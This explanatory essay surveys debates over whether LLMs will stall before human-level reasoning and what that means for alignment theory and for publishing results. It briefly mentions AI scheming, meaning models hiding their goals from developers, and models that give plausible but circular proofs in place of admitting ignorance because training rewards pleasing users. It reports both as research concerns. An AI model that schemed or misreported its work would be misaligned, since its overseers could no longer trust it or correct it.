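# Will AI progress stall before human-level reasoning, and what would that mean for theoretical alignment research?

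## What the dispute is about

AI safety researchers disagree about how far current methods of building AI will go. Most of today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that companies train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. Some researchers expect these systems to become dangerously capable with ordinary improvements. Others expect them to stall before they reason as well as skilled people do, until someone finds at least one missing fundamental idea. The forecast matters a good deal to people who work on the theory of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because one of their results might be the missing idea.

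Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about how a reasoner with limited time can notice that its concepts fit the world badly and work out better ones. She wanted the theorem for safety, since a designer who understands how a machine revises its concepts can better predict what it will do afterwards. But an engineer might use the same proof to build such a machine, so she has to decide whether to publish it, show it to a few colleagues or keep it private. Researchers in her position do sometimes keep their work private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long active in this kind of theory, decided in 2018 to keep most new results private by default. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI that would learn as the brain does, explains in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that he withholds his own ideas about what LLMs lack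 because nothing is lost if they are wrong, and spreading them could bring dangerous AI a little sooner if they are right.

Whether her theorem is dangerous depends partly on which of two forecasts is true. One, the insight-gap view, is that dangerous capability needs at least one fundamental idea that nobody has yet applied. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends it in a written debate with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). He thinks that a very strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them. He considers the performance of current systems only weak evidence that they have the rest. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes holds a more specific version of this view, that intelligence has a fairly simple core which the human cortex has and LLMs lack.

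The few-insights view is the forecast that present methods plus ordinary engineering and research will reach dangerous capability. That research may produce new ideas, but only of the kind that well-funded laboratories find in their normal work. Demski, who holds this view with some doubts, notes that twice since 2022 companies changed how they train LLMs and got much better systems. He expects more such changes, and he adds that a failed method does little to set back capability research, because the laboratory can try another. The few-insights view is probably the majority opinion. Byrnes, who opposes it, guesses that over 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, though his figure is an impression and not a survey result.

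If the few-insights view is right, the date of dangerous AI depends mostly on chips, data and engineering, so publishing the theorem would do little to bring that date forward. If the insight-gap view is right, the date depends on new ideas, and hers could be one of them. In Byrnes's picture, progress depends mainly on researchers who play with toy models and post the results on public sites, which is more or less how her theorem would be published. But the insight-gap view also usually gives theory more years to become useful, and even if an idea is missing, most theorems about reasoning will not supply it.

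### Theory and experiment in alignment

The Alignment Forum post *My research agenda and work* divides most alignment work roughly into empirical study of current systems and theory about idealised agents. An empirical researcher tests an existing model for deception or other bad behaviour, changes the training and tests again. A theorist may never work with a model at all. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of theory that studies idealised agents, ask how an agent can reason about a world that is larger than itself and contains it, or when an agent that can rewrite its own code has good reason to trust its next version. Because an answer would not be about any particular product, it could hold for machines that nobody has built, but it could also turn out to be irrelevant to the machines that people do build.

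Some theoretical work stays closer to real neural networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants a theory of training that would forecast when a model is likely to begin scheming, or pursuing its own goals while hiding them from its developers. Developers could then intervene before the model causes harm and before they have spent the money to train it. The institute warns that without such a forecast, developers are using trial and error to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a person.

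### How developers make an LLM

The two forecasts differ on what one training method can produce. That method begins with pretraining on text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to give the token that came next a higher probability. Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over a very large body of text. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of the reasoning that people write down.

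The next step is training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the LLM's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then use its scores as the reward for training the LLM.

Since 2024, developers have added a large amount of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to model training, using problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and programming tasks. Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that the model writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. An update then makes similar chains more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong, and the process repeats with another problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind had already produced programs that matched or beat people at Atari games, Go and Dota 2.

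Demski gives each training method a limit. Pretraining can at best match what people produce in large quantities. Ratings raise the limit to people's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one. In practice the system falls short of that, because raters often work quickly and the second model learns their judgement imperfectly. RLVR raises the limit again, because the grade no longer comes from a person. How much it does so depends on whether habits of reasoning that succeed on checkable problems carry over to other problems. A computer can check our mathematician's finished proof, for example, but no program can reliably determine whether she has picked the right thing to prove.

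Sceptics about LLMs also consider these later stages. Byrnes says that LLMs will not become superintelligent through RLVR, training on images and other non-text data, or extra software around the model. Leading companies no longer sell systems trained only to predict text, so a forecast about text prediction alone would not cover their current products.

### Three meanings of "stall"

People who say that AI progress will stall may mean that it will slow down, that it will stop at a ceiling, or that it will continue without ever reaching certain abilities. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

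*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* describes a slowdown in which progress continues at a lower rate, with bottlenecks overcome slowly and painfully and the best performance creeping upward everywhere except in coding. (The title refers to a financial bubble, in which companies could earn too little from a technology that is useful and still improving.) Slow progress delays human-level reasoning, but isn't by itself a reason to think that LLMs will never reach it.

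A stronger claim is that AI progress will stop at some ceiling. Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that LLMs learn mostly from what humans have produced, so a halt somewhere in the human range would be no coincidence. Demski conceded that this defeated his argument as he first stated it, and he based his case on RLVR and its likely successors instead.

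LLMs could continue to lack certain abilities even if they progress rapidly and have no ceiling on anything they already do. Byrnes made this point in June 2026 in a correction to his 2023 post, where he stood by the post's substance but regretted the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to chess engines, which show no sign of a plateau. The 2026 version of Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, yet nobody expects Stockfish to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said LLMs may keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at the things an AI would need to transform the world. He allows that this could still be called a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would be stuck at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia.

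This claim divides the insight-gap view from the few-insights view, and it is the hardest of the three to test. Measurements can refute a claimed slowdown, and a model can refute a claimed ceiling by passing it. But rising scores in mathematics or programming refute the claim that an ability is missing only if the tests require that ability. Testing the claim therefore depends largely on whether sceptics say in advance what LLMs will fail to do. Byrnes mostly declines to, for the reasons already given. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, identifies the missing ability as abduction, the creative step of inventing a cause to explain a surprising fact. The paper accepts that LLMs have mastered deduction and induction but calls them "structurally incapable" of the leap that scientific invention requires, and it uses Einstein's thought experiments as its model of such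 a leap.

The comparison with chess shows that a system can improve endlessly and still have a permanent gap, but it does not show that LLMs have one. A chess engine can only output moves, whereas an LLM can write a program, run it and read the result, so the case for a permanent limit needs a different argument. A weakness that has lasted several years also need not be permanent. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* discusses a class of mistakes that models often repeat even when a user prompts them to reflect, but its author allows that enough scale and effort might make the whole class disappear, probably all at once.

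Another question is whether an AI would need the missing ability to be dangerous. Demski imagines a model that could draw every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge. It might never form a really new concept, and so would count as having stalled, but he thinks it would arguably already be quite dangerous.

### Why a stall would not show AI to be safe

Byrnes argues that worry about AI could still be justified if LLMs stall. He has little patience with the opposite inference, which he finds all over the public debate. One of his examples is an essay by Venkatesh Rao, who argues that a language model will not become a powerful agent but that an AI with a robot body could, and treats that as more or less settling the matter. Byrnes replies that if powerful AI needs robot bodies, people will sooner or later build AIs with robot bodies, and the question of what those machines would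 do is still open. Another example is Sarah Constantin's "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agrees that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone and that giving it human values is very hard. She doubts only that scaling up LLMs will produce it soon.

If LLMs stall before human-level reasoning, we would learn that they will not become dangerous, but nothing about the design that comes next. Byrnes would worry slightly less if LLMs were enough to reach human-level reasoning, because he expects their successor to be far cheaper to train and more prone to scheming.

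A stall might allow more time for alignment research. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argued that without the success of LLMs there is no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years, which would be "a big sigh of relief". Another replied that computing has become cheap enough to matter regardless of LLMs' success. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so many more people could afford to experiment at that scale. The second commenter thought such reasons alone justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, which is still too high for relief.

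Scott Alexander reaches a similar figure by a different method in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years should last about *t* more. In its simplest form, the chance of waiting more than *s* further years is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the median wait is *t* and there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within *t*/3 years. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was introduced in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years. For a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives the same chance within about five years. The rule isn't based on anything specific to AI, and Alexander must also assume that a single discovery of the right size would be enough.

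### How many ideas, how deep, and who finds them

That assumption does not sharply separate the two forecasts. Alexander suggests thinking of AI methods as a family tree and asking how far back AGI and LLMs will share an ancestor. Of two prominent critics of LLMs, Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the LLM, and Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post makes finer distinctions. One person might doubt only that the current design will reach AGI by being scaled up. Another might doubt that a transformer trained to model language will reach AGI, but expect a transformer trained on other data or for another objective to succeed. A third might doubt that a language model built on the transformer will reach AGI, but expect a language model with some other architecture or training process to succeed. Someone with only the mildest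 of these doubts may be predicting little more than another year of ordinary research.

The number of discoveries AGI needs matters as well as their size. If it needs several, each building on the one before, the waits for them add up and Alexander's figure of three years no longer applies. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI probably does need several, of a kind that most people never make and an "epochal genius" makes a few times in a lifetime.

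Demski thinks LLMs can take over much of the labour of AI research, which would free human researchers to think more creatively and bring the next change of method sooner. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would much more than double the speed of the relevant research, because he thinks the companies aren't working on it. Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm only in the way that earlier research tools have helped. The question also matters to the mathematician with the theorem, because if LLMs would soon reach her result without her, keeping it unpublished would delay very little.

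Because all of this comes in degrees, the forecasts are best stated as probabilities, and they differ widely. In the 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen challenged Demski's 60% for AGI by 2030 and put the chance that the leading companies' current work gets there by then below 4%. Demski admitted that his median date for superintelligence had swung between a few years and several decades, depending on whom he had talked to last. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wiblin (2026) interviewed in July, also thinks in probabilities and believes AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) had already concluded that some people should do work that would be useful if AGI arrives in 20 or 50 years, while others prepare for the next ten.

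## Arguments that a fundamental idea is still missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely because he believes that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that people, unlike evolution, have found few of them.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives search, probability distributions and gradient descent (improving a network through many small corrections) as examples of the large ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind. He thinks people will first build AGI by combining some set of ideas of this size, and that many of them can only be found by a great thinker who already has the previous one. He believes the set is not yet complete, though in principle it could be, and he says he doesn't hold this belief very strongly.

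How far away AGI is then depends on how many ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the date with Erlang distributions, which describe the total wait for several events that happen one after another. Suppose each idea is equally likely to arrive at any moment and takes 1/λ years on average. If AGI needs *k* more ideas in sequence, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

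With an average wait of ten years per idea (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of AGI within ten years is about 63% if one idea is missing, 26% if two are and 8% if three are. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know how many ideas are missing, so he would combine the estimates for several possible numbers and then adjust for how many people do original research. In 2023 he gave, with very little confidence, a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years or so and a median date around 2075.

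### Evolution's search and the researchers' search

Evolution varied many parts of the brain's design over an enormous span of time. It also got rich feedback, because each design had to turn years of seeing, moving and playing with ideas into a capable mind. Carl Shulman, whose argument Benson-Tilsen's essay discusses, suggests that researchers with enough computing power could run a big evolutionary search of their own. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but doesn't expect it to happen soon. He expects early attempts to produce almost nothing beyond what the designers built in, because the shortcuts that make a simulation feasible would also rule out some of the directions that real evolution could search. A simulated evolution that kept producing abilities its designers had not built in would be good evidence against his view.

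Shulman also argues that the computing power used in machine learning has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of AI's history, so the field is quickly working through the amounts that AGI might need. That matters only if a lack of computing power is what holds the field back. Benson-Tilsen thinks original thought about intelligence is scarcer and has grown much less, since many new researchers scale up, apply or vary existing ideas. Some people cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit computing power beat methods that encode human knowledge. Benson-Tilsen similarly replies that someone still has to invent the general methods.

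Benson-Tilsen's claim that people have few of the necessary ideas is hard to check, because the same idea can come in weak and strong versions. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and some people conclude that self-play gives AI an endless supply of training data. He replies that the self-play of children, or of evolution, has far more structure than a program playing a copy of itself. That is reasonable, but a sceptic could make the same reply whenever a laboratory adds memory or continual learning to its models. To be testable, the claim has to specify what the systems can and can't do.

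### Originating an idea and copying one

The ability that matters most to Benson-Tilsen is gaining ideas "originarily", meaning being the source of one's own grasp of them rather than copying them or otherwise taking them over from someone else. The idea need not be new to the world. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that there are infinitely many primes has originated the idea, even though Euclid had it long before. Benson-Tilsen thinks children do most of their learning this way. For example, they form the concept of a chair largely on their own and then learn to attach the word "chair" to it. He says LLMs and image generators don't learn concepts this way.

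In the 2023 essay he accepts that LLMs can combine their concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them. But he thinks the concepts are fixed and partial, and that an LLM will not rework them to fit a new context as a person would. At some point it will fail to recognise or use a new analogy, well before a person would. More training gives it more partial concepts, but mostly ones already in the data.

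A new proof therefore doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen if it uses only familiar concepts. Nor does fluent use of a concept, because a modern LLM could have copied it from its training text, which contains so much of what people have written. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before some concept existed and see whether it arrives at the concept, then adapts it to different kinds of problems. Another would be to see whether an LLM can solve a mathematical problem by introducing a definition that mathematicians later find useful elsewhere. One success might be luck, since even a short program that prints thousands of random definitions will occasionally print a good one. Repeated success would count heavily against Benson-Tilsen if the model itself selected the definitions worth keeping.

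The mathematician's theorem about revising concepts concerns this ability. If Benson-Tilsen is right about what LLMs lack, the theorem is closer to the missing idea than most alignment theory is.

### Three signs of a gap

Benson-Tilsen sees three differences between LLMs and people as signs that LLMs lack some of what makes a strong mind. LLMs do poorly on tasks that are really novel or creative, they need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and their abilities are very uneven. Demski accepted all three as descriptions of the LLMs of 2025, but he doesn't think these differences are fundamental.

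Some of the evidence about novelty was anecdotal. Demski found that an LLM could teach him category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as an interactive textbook could, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same knowledge in a somewhat new way. He had not tried this with models trained to reason at length, and models have since become much better at mathematics, so the anecdote is now weak evidence for a lasting gap.

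The difference in data is easier to measure. If a system learned as much as a person does from about the same amount of experience, this sign of a missing idea would disappear. Demski points out that researchers have already narrowed the gap in small models. But closing it would not settle the whole argument, because a system could learn quickly from examples and still be bad at forming concepts it has no examples of.

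Benson-Tilsen infers from the uneven spread of LLMs' abilities that their knowledge doesn't come from the kind of understanding that would produce it in a person. A person who could do everything an LLM can do would know law, medicine, physics and programming at an expert level. We would expect her to notice connections between these fields that no specialist had seen, but an LLM with the same knowledge achieves much less.

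When someone talks sensibly about category theory, we can safely assume that they can also recognise its structures in unfamiliar places and say what would change if a definition changed. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that we can't assume the same of an LLM, because developers optimise LLMs for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by existing data. Some of the best evidence of understanding comes from work that is slow, hard to score and rarely demonstrated. So when an LLM does something impressive, he thinks we should raise our opinion of the LLM but also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we had supposed.

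When AI succeeds at a task, it is sometimes reasonable to conclude that the task didn't require general intelligence after all, as with chess, which people once thought did. But no success could change the mind of someone who always draws that conclusion. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, says that today's LLMs should lead people to expect AGI somewhat sooner. His own expectations should shift much more if a model succeeds at long projects with no agreed way of scoring them, in areas where it had few examples to follow.

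People who confidently expect AGI soon seem to him to assume that LLMs have been succeeding at more and more novel tasks and will continue to do so. He asks what justifies expecting this to continue. Mateusz, an attendee at a live session of the debate, gave a reason for doubt. Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named, but there would probably be others that nobody had named yet. If there are many such shortcomings, they could support the sceptic's case even if no single one is a deep gap. Demski thinks laboratories can simply work through them.

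### The argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar forecast from reading about brain algorithms. In the comments on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he explained that this reading had convinced him that dangerous capability requires reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. He believes this kind of learning is central to human thought. The LLMs of April 2023 used it only in RLHF, an optional adjustment at the end of training, and he said RLHF didn't count.

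Byrnes also saw it as significant that LLMs had succeeded largely by avoiding reinforcement learning. Researchers had tried for decades to build programs that plan flexibly, breaking a goal into smaller goals and revising them along the way, but had never got this to work really well. Since reinforcement learning does work well in brains, he concluded that some of the ideas that make it work were still undiscovered.

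Byrnes generalizes the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers do, but the theories contradict one another and the simulations based on them are toy models. If any of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, including inventing new sciences. Nobody can, so at least one powerful learning algorithm must remain undiscovered.

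One possible reply to Byrnes is that AI researchers may already know the cortex's algorithm in another form. Real neurons can't carry out backpropagation, the calculation used to train artificial networks, in its usual form, but the cortex might do something equivalent that nobody has recognised. The mystery would then be about biology, and AI researchers might already have the important idea. A working theory of the cortex that turned out to be a version of known deep learning would badly damage Byrnes's argument.

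Even if the brain uses an unknown algorithm, LLMs might reach the same abilities in a different way. Byrnes believes they won't, but *Foom & Doom 1* says that it doesn't argue for this. So the brain is much stronger evidence for his claim that a better method exists than for his claim that LLMs will fall short.

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about how much is missing. Byrnes expects a fairly simple core, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a quite small genome and because little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. People with that one brain design then developed farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. This counts somewhat against the claim that a strong mind needs many separate ideas. But a simple core could still be hard to find, since searching for even a short program can take a very long time.

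An AGI in Byrnes's sense could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. He expects LLMs never to be capable of such projects, whatever developers add to them. An LLM that succeeded would refute him, but perhaps too late to help much in planning alignment research. Byrnes also points out that a person can get much better at piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without anyone redesigning her brain. This suggests an earlier test, because an LLM that regularly picked up unfamiliar skills this way, with no special training from its developer, would have much of what Byrnes says is missing.

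### Which systems should fall short

In the 2023 post, Byrnes sorted possible designs for transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) into six classes, A to F. Classes A and B are LLMs. Class C is broader and includes systems that resemble or contain LLMs. The remaining classes use quite different algorithms, and the important division among them is between deep neural networks (D) and systems that learn in some other way (E).

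He gave A and B a low probability, mainly on theoretical grounds. He also gave C a fairly low probability, but less confidently, because such a broad class must contain many designs he had never thought of. He thought E was the most likely because the brain's networks aren't "deep" in the engineer's sense and differ from artificial ones in other ways. As far as he knew, he was the only full-time researcher on AI's existential risks who thought so. He put almost no weight on F.

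These classes do not correspond exactly to the two forecasts. If AGI combined an LLM with a fundamentally new method of learning, it would belong in class C, which Byrnes thought unlikely, but the insight-gap view would still be right. Byrnes studies AGI that uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world works, imagines the results of possible actions and chooses among them. He says this kind of AGI could fall in C, D or E, and that the difference between D and E matters little for safety. He also allows for a weaker form of his forecast, in which LLMs keep improving but so slowly that some other design reaches AGI first.

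### What reinforcement learning since 2024 does to the argument

Developers have since added a great deal of the reinforcement learning that Byrnes said LLM training lacked. They did so through RLVR, which came from ordinary laboratory research, and the improvement that followed fits his belief that reinforcement learning matters. RLVR would largely answer his objection if that had been the only deficiency he saw, but he described it as one of many, and he doesn't expect RLVR to make up for the rest.

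Byrnes explained more of his reasoning in early 2026 on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. An LLM first learns to continue tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of human data. When given a problem, he says, it mostly does what people did in similar situations. Later training complicates this, but he still thinks most of an LLM's power comes from imitation. He contrasts this with human brains, which get their power from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. The episode's list of topics calls RLVR a "thin layer" of consequentialism, or choosing actions for their results.

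In June 2026 a reader suggested to Byrnes that the obvious path to AGI was an LLM trained in a huge variety of reinforcement-learning environments. The reader had the impression that reinforcement learning took about 20% of training computation and might one day take 80% or 95%. Byrnes replied that his definition of "LLM" already includes more and better reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and that he still expects this approach to fall short of AGI. He has never published his full argument, so outsiders can't judge all his reasons.

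Others can judge Byrnes's prediction that LLMs will struggle more the further a task is from anything on the internet, in books or in data that companies have paid for. He admitted to Shapira that if he had been forced to guess earlier, LLMs' achievements would probably have surprised him. Shapira doubted that this weakness offers much protection, because much programming, including dangerous programming, stays close to what people have written before. Byrnes treats the danger as a separate question, since LLMs might do terrible damage without ever matching the brain.

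RLVR would provide the clearest evidence against Byrnes's view if it made a model skilled in a field with almost no human record to imitate. Programs have done this in games, where the rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of rounds. Success would be much stronger evidence in experimental science or business, where trials are slow and the goal may need rethinking.

### Why nobody has found it yet

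In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post, a reader asked why so many well-funded researchers haven't found the missing idea, if an important one is missing. Byrnes replied with the example of belief propagation, an algorithm for working out probabilities in a network of connected events, in which each point passes messages to its neighbours. Judea Pearl published it in 1982, and Byrnes asked why nobody had published it in 1962, or in 1922.

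One answer was that hardly anyone would have worked on belief propagation before computers, when it was difficult to test and had little prospect of use, so it had arrived at a pretty normal time. Byrnes wasn't convinced, because the same reasoning should apply to the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies. The modern version appeared in 1965, but people had the gist of it in 1942 and 1932, and Gauss had the basic idea in 1805. Besides, a 1960s mainframe could have run belief propagation.

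Counted from those mainframes, the delay was about twenty years, in a much smaller field than today's. So a useful idea can go unnoticed for a while, but the example is weak evidence of how long one would stay unnoticed with thousands of people looking for it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that carries a $1 million prize and might have a short, elegant proof that nobody has found yet.

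Another objection was that there may be no single missing idea. The reader who had raised the question doubted that one or a few advances would make machines as good at reinforcement learning as people, and expected many small improvements instead. Someone else pointed out that deep learning had advanced this way, quickly but through a long series of refinements such as better optimisers and network designs. Brain-inspired reinforcement learning might do the same once it took off. The insight-gap view would then be much less distinctive, because well-funded laboratories are good at making small refinements.

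Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives some support to this by listing landmarks on the way to modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with RLHF in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps between them have shrunk from decades to a few years, although recent steps may look like landmarks only because they are recent. Another commenter on Byrnes's post recalled predicting in 2015 that the networks of the day mainly lacked a flexible way to route information according to context. Two years later, the transformer provided one. This is one person's recollection, but it is an example of a missing idea being found quickly.

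The idea may also exist already and be missing only from current products. One commenter who shared Byrnes's doubts about LLMs feared that various people already know most of what AGI requires. If so, someone still has to combine the pieces and make them work at scale, but that could happen soon. The case for a long wait would weaken considerably if laboratories made the next few large advances by combining methods already in the literature.

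### LeCun and Sutskever

Two of the best-known figures in deep learning also think that scale isn't enough, though their claims differ. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun as saying, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." LeCun regards LLMs themselves as a dead end and would replace them. That is a stronger claim than the quoted sentence, which even someone who expects AGI from LLMs could accept, because developers no longer rely on scaling alone. LeCun would be proved wrong if an LLM, with whatever further training and software its developers had added, solved unfamiliar problems as well as skilled people do.

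Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that did much to show the power of scale. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". His claim is about where the next gains will come from and leaves open how deep the new ideas must be, so Demski could accept it too. Sutskever assumes that this research will use big computers, while Byrnes fears a different kind, since Byrnes guesses that people could train a human-level AGI on something like a single consumer graphics card. Sutskever's claim would look wrong if the largest gains of the next few years came from bigger runs of the same training methods.

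## Arguments that existing methods need little more

Abram Demski told Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around human level. He was thinking of how quickly LLMs had moved through the human range. By his rough grading, OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-2 like a middle-schooler in 2019, GPT-3 like a high-schooler in 2020 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, though in every subject at once. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached graduate level a year later. On this argument, there is little obvious reason for such steady progress to level off just where the best people are.

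Demski knew that the grades were rough, since GPT-4 did very well on the SAT's mathematics section but still made elementary arithmetic mistakes. Benson-Tilsen's objection that LLMs learn mostly from human work defeated the argument. Someone who learns only by imitating past essays could improve every year and then stop once they matched those essays. So Demski bases his case on the later stages of training.

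### How each training method moves the ceiling

A model that writes programs for sorting long lists illustrates the limits that Demski gives for the three training methods. After pretraining, it writes at best as well as the people whose programs it has read. Human ratings can take it further, because a programmer may recognize the faster of two programs as better without being able to write it. With RLVR, a computer runs and times the program, so one that is faster than anything people have written earns a high reward even if nobody understands why it is fast. The limit is then what a computer can check, and Demski points out that we can test performance far above human level.

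He expects more changes of method partly because of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. It persuaded him that the leading laboratories were willing to change their current method when its returns fell.

The ceiling is probably lower than "whatever a computer can check", because the check also has to come quickly. Evolution in effect selected on whole lives, as Benson-Tilsen points out, while developers mostly score single short tasks. So training strongly reinforces habits that help within a task, but only weakly reinforces those that help over years of work.

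He also doubts that the training data contain what a strong mind needs. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the failed ideas that led to it. A few, such as Pólya and Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but even they could not report most of their thinking. Demski answers that a model need not copy these habits of thought from anyone, because as developers reward it for proving harder theorems, memorised tactics will stop being enough and it will have to invent new abstractions in its chain of reasoning. A probable crux of the whole debate, he said, is whether the important parts of intelligence are within reach of the networks and data that laboratories will soon have.

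Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the need for a written record of discovery, but it can only reinforce a chain of reasoning that the model has produced at least once. If the model sometimes finds a useful new abstraction, training can make this more common, but more training of the same kind won't help a model that never finds one.

### The deductive and inductive closures

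Demski uses two ideas from a live session of the debate to describe how far these methods might go. The first is the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Suppose one journal reports that a drug shuts down a certain enzyme in a parasite, and another journal, with different readers, reports that the parasite dies without that enzyme. An LLM that has read both could infer that the drug kills the parasite, though nobody has said so.

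The second is the "inductive closure", which also includes general rules that the known facts suggest but don't strictly imply. Someone who sees that an unknown function turns 1 into 5, 2 into 8 and 10 into 32 will guess that it multiplies by three and adds two. Deduction alone can't establish this rule, because infinitely many other functions fit the same three pairs. A model could alternate between deducing and guessing. If K is its present knowledge, D adds every deduction and I adds every good guess, the model goes from K to D(K), then to I(D(K)), then to D(I(D(K))), and so on.

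Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues as evidence that LLMs can take the inductive step. After training only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, an LLM could sometimes write out the function's code. As Benson-Tilsen understood the result, the model had attached a new label to mental elements it already had, and he thinks the important part is getting the elements. Demski felt that anyone could argue this way by taking whatever LLMs haven't done yet and calling it fundamental. I think Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument about this experiment, since a rule like "times three, plus two" uses only familiar parts. But Demski claims only that LLMs are a little creative and likely to become more so.

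He doubted whether LLMs could reach even the deductive closure. When he asked the models of the time to prove a new theorem, they usually gave a plausible argument that somewhere assumed what it was supposed to prove, and newer versions only made the mistake harder to spot. He blamed this mainly on training that rewards models for giving users what they ask for, even when they should admit that they don't know. If he is right, better training would fix the problem without any deep new idea. Formal proof checkers should also help, because they reject a circular proof however persuasive it sounds.

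A larger difficulty is that nearly everything in the deductive closure is useless. A program could list true statements of arithmetic forever without producing one of interest to a mathematician. To do science this way, a model must be able to choose which conclusions to look for, which is close to the creativity that Benson-Tilsen says is missing. Still, for tasks where useful conclusions are easy to recognise, such as finding software flaws, a model could do a great deal by search and deduction alone.

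### Fixing one shortcoming after another

Mateusz, who attended the live session, took his objection about unnamed shortcomings from debates over AI risk. In those debates, a worried person names a way AI could go wrong and an optimist suggests a remedy. After several rounds, the worried person says the optimist should expect to die of a problem nobody has named. Mateusz thought Demski was now in the optimist's position.

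Demski replied that failure has different consequences in the two cases. Once an AI is superintelligent, the first problem that safety researchers miss may kill everyone. When capability researchers miss a problem, they get a disappointing model and try again, so they don't need a theory of intelligence that covers every shortcoming in advance. He also thinks they don't need to fix every shortcoming, because LLMs could keep some basic limitations and still become good enough at AI research to take over much of the fixing.

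This is a good reply to the claim that the companies must fail, but it gives little indication of when they will succeed. Retries cost money, and Demski expects the money to run short. He attributes much of recent progress to exponential growth in computing investment, and he thinks that growth can't continue beyond 2030 unless something quite extreme happens. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, his probability of it arriving in any given later year falls sharply. So his short timeline depends on the remaining problems being few enough, or easy enough, to fix while investment is still growing.

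Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the necessary ideas are easy to find. He argues that nobody should expect a given piece of silicon to contain them by luck, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges. Demski replies that steel becomes a bridge much more often when people are trying to build one. In his experience, a person can sit down and improve a typical algorithm, and a few improvements can make it ten or a hundred times faster. AI capabilities seem to him like a similar problem, since researchers can try an idea and see whether it works. His argument is convincing for shortcomings that lower a score, but repeated attempts help much less when nobody knows how to measure the missing ability.

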